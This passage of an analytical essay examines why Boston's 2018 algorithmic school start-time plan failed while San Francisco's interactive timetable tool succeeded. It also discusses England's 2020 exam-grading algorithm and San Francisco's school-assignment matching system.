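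But the calculation did not protect the officials for long. Within a week of publishing the timetable, Chang had to explain to a hostile, mostly white audience that the old timetable favoured white children. At the same meeting, Chang and committee members acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect learning in elementary school. That was a significant retreat from the "abundance of research" on one of the plan's main drawbacks. The Boston Globe's *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like the Answer* (2018) concluded that the algorithm had "fueled the conflict and made the choices stark". Few parents had previously thought about the connection between high school start times and teenagers' sleep.

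There was a public argument about values, as Coyle and Weller would expect, but the written objective did little to start it. The district had stated its aims for months without much protest. Parents started to argue only after the committee had voted, when they saw how those aims would change their own mornings.

Coyle's example in the Brookings essay also involves an aim that became public too late. When the pandemic cancelled England's school-leaving exams in 2020, the exam regulator set grades with an algorithm designed to prevent grade inflation at each school. This aim conflicted with being fair to individual pupils, especially those who had done well in difficult circumstances. Although the aim was precise enough for a computer, the government had not stated it beforehand, so the people it affected did not know about it. If the government had stated it, Coyle writes, statisticians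 might have warned about the consequences.

### Why Boston's plan failed

*Bus Routing Optimization*, which Boston officials wrote with the MIT team, attributes the plan's failure to the amount of change it involved. The plan would have given 85% of schools a new start time, with a median shift of one hour, and the communities that stood to lose objected loudly. Chang similarly wrote in the letter withdrawing the plan that it "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Dorchester Reporter printed the letter in full in *BPS Will Not Implement New Bell Times After Community Rebuke*.

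But the objective determined how much start times changed. The district could have added a penalty for each minute that a school's start time moved, or ruled out any shift of more than an hour. Either change would have made the timetable worse on some of the other goals. Goodman thinks more stability would have meant less equity, because the existing times were so unequal. That is probably true, but the size of the sacrifice matters. Many people might have accepted a one-hour limit if it had cost the district one-tenth of the savings, whereas a loss of nine-tenths would have given officials a much better defence of the plan.

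Goodman herself puts more weight on the consultation. The district had asked people what they valued in the abstract but gave them no way to try out the model or see the trade-offs each choice involved. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a study of language-model agents that help people with optimisation problems, also attributes the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. Joichi Ito, then at MIT, thought people who understood the plan's aims would have agreed it was better on the whole, but was less sure that privileged families would give up good start times.

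Ito's explanation is hard to reconcile with what parents told reporters. Many understood why high schools should start later and supported the change, but did not see why their own child's school had to move so far. One mother told the committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted." The survey had found a strong preference for starting between 8:00 and 8:30. A better explanation of the algorithm would not have changed the start time their school was given.

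Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". Self-interest was certainly part of the parents' opposition. MIT team members noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier areas, which tended to have the best start times already. But Bertsimas assumed that the big picture was right, and the NAACP, which also objected, had no good start times to protect. Parents also knew things that the model left out, such as what a single parent with five children would have to pay for longer after-school care.

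Leaving stability out of the objective and publishing the timetable late seem to deserve most of the blame, and each made the other worse. If families had seen a draft before the vote, the district would have learned how much they cared about stability while it could still change the penalties. Goodman accepts that some families might have rejected any large change, however well the district explained it.

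### Exploring the options in San Francisco

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its start times. California had become the first state to require later starts, no earlier than 8:00 for middle schools and 8:30 for high schools, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Its schools had as many as 18 different start times.

Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian instead wanted solutions that were "not necessarily 'the best', but simply 'good enough'", according to an account by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. They used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. The program narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables. District officials could then tick boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add constraints, such as an earliest time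 for a school, and see the best timetables that remained. This is close to Brill's idea of having a model generate varied alternatives, except that officials could keep asking for new ones.

Speed matters because officials' wishes are hard to turn into constraints. *Let's Have a Conversation* points out that people in this situation think in terms such as "try not to change things too much for everyone else", which nobody can enter directly into an optimiser. If each attempt takes days of a researcher's time, officials can try only a few. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin model how officials and researchers work and conclude that making the two groups less dependent on each other matters more than making either one faster. Officials who can explore the options themselves do not have to wait for the researchers.

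By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. All 133 schools got updated schedules that year, and the district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. The timetable also made many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. An objective based only on bus costs would have given this no weight.

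The new times did not provoke a revolt like Boston's. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says that a majority approved of them in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. But Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on a survey of the same changes, reports 6,304 responses. The larger figure may be the number of people the district asked, in which case fewer than a quarter replied.

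Patel's results also suggest that, even after a more careful process, people were judging the start times more than the process itself. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second and 1.84 for those who got their third. Satisfaction was 0.031 points lower for each minute later that a school's start moved, or about 1.5 points for the 50 minutes between one slot and the next. It also differed by race, averaging 2.98 among Black respondents and 3.41 among Asian respondents.

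It is also unclear how much those families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents among the tools' users, along with principals, administrators and transport coordinators, but the researchers' own descriptions mostly mention policymakers and district leaders. If officials did nearly all the exploring, the San Francisco case still shows that a district can usefully improve its understanding of its trade-offs before it commits, but we learn less from it about opening the choice to the public.

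### Families who did not behave as the model assumed

The same district had already had trouble with an algorithm whose aims were explicit. San Francisco asked families to rank schools and gave priority to some applicants, such as siblings and children from underserved areas. A matching algorithm then used the rankings and priorities to assign children to schools. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied parents' experiences, district policies and elementary school applications to find out why the system had disappointed people.

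They identified four sets of values that the district wanted the system to support:

- transparency, predictability and simplicity
- equity and diversity
- quality schools
- community and continuity

The algorithm's theoretical properties were supposed to serve these values, but only if families behaved as the model assumed. Parents had to know enough about the schools to rank them, trust the system enough to rank them honestly, and be able to get their child to whichever school the algorithm chose. Many parents couldn't do all of this. Priority at a popular school across the city, for example, didn't help a parent who couldn't get a child there by 8 a.m. Poorer families often faced the greatest obstacles.

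The district voted to abandon the system and design a new one. Readers of the system's official aims would have found little to object to, because the mistakes were in the assumptions connecting those aims to the results. Coyle and Weller's argument covers objectives and weights, but a district can publish both and still leave assumptions like these hidden in the model. The parents who could have corrected them often had the least time to study the model.

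*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) also uses this system to argue that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The form lets parents rank schools, but not say that the district should improve a nearby one. The spreadsheet for start times was more flexible because its users could add conditions instead of only ranking what the program offered.

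For school assignment, the district chose zones that each contain several schools, and families can state preferences among them. The district approved this policy in 2020 for use from the 2026–27 school year. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo write in *Optimization Meets Participation* that their work informed the policy's design.

### Seeing the result while it can still change

The cases suggest that people need to see draft results, not just a list of aims, before officials commit. Boston's parents had months to comment on the aims but saw the timetable only after the vote. San Francisco's officials looked at many timetables while they could still change their constraints. A state could do the same in districting by publishing draft plans and letting residents change a criterion to see how the plans change, though political parties would also use the tool, mostly to look for ways to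 gain seats.

Consultation also needs to cover individual cases. Goodman suggests a "due process tool" that would show how changing the result for one person or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. The Henderson School's parents could have used it to find out how many extra buses the district would need to keep their 8:30 start. The district would have had trouble refusing over one extra bus, and if it needed twenty, the parents would at least have had a reason for the decision.

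A right to reject the result is harder to design, because how useful it is depends on what happens after a rejection. When Boston dropped its plan, it kept a timetable that started three-quarters of its high school students before 8 a.m. and gave the best times disproportionately to whiter, richer schools. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be hard on schools whose day ran from 9:30 until after 4:10. Families with good start times could defeat the plan without offering anything better. In San Francisco, the old timetable would soon have been illegal, so nobody could win just by blocking every alternative. Districting is usually more like San Francisco, because population changes make most old maps unlawful after each census.

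That legal deadline is also one of several reasons not to credit the spreadsheet with San Francisco's success. The state legislature had already settled the most contested aim, later starts for teenagers. Schools were teaching online when the district chose the new times, so families had fewer routines to protect. The researchers had learned from Boston, and they wrote most of the published accounts of how well the new approach worked. Nobody can say how much the interactive process contributed without comparing San Francisco to a similar district that adopted new times in the usual way.

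News reports are also a biased source of cases because they cover the plans that cause an uproar. If a formula kept a dispute out of public view, as Porter predicts, there would be no protest to report. Boston's bus routes could be an example. Removing 50 buses probably meant a longer walk or ride for some children. Their parents may have thought this reasonable, or may never have learned that a program had weighed their child's walk against the cost of a bus. Someone would have to ask the families whose stops moved to find out which.
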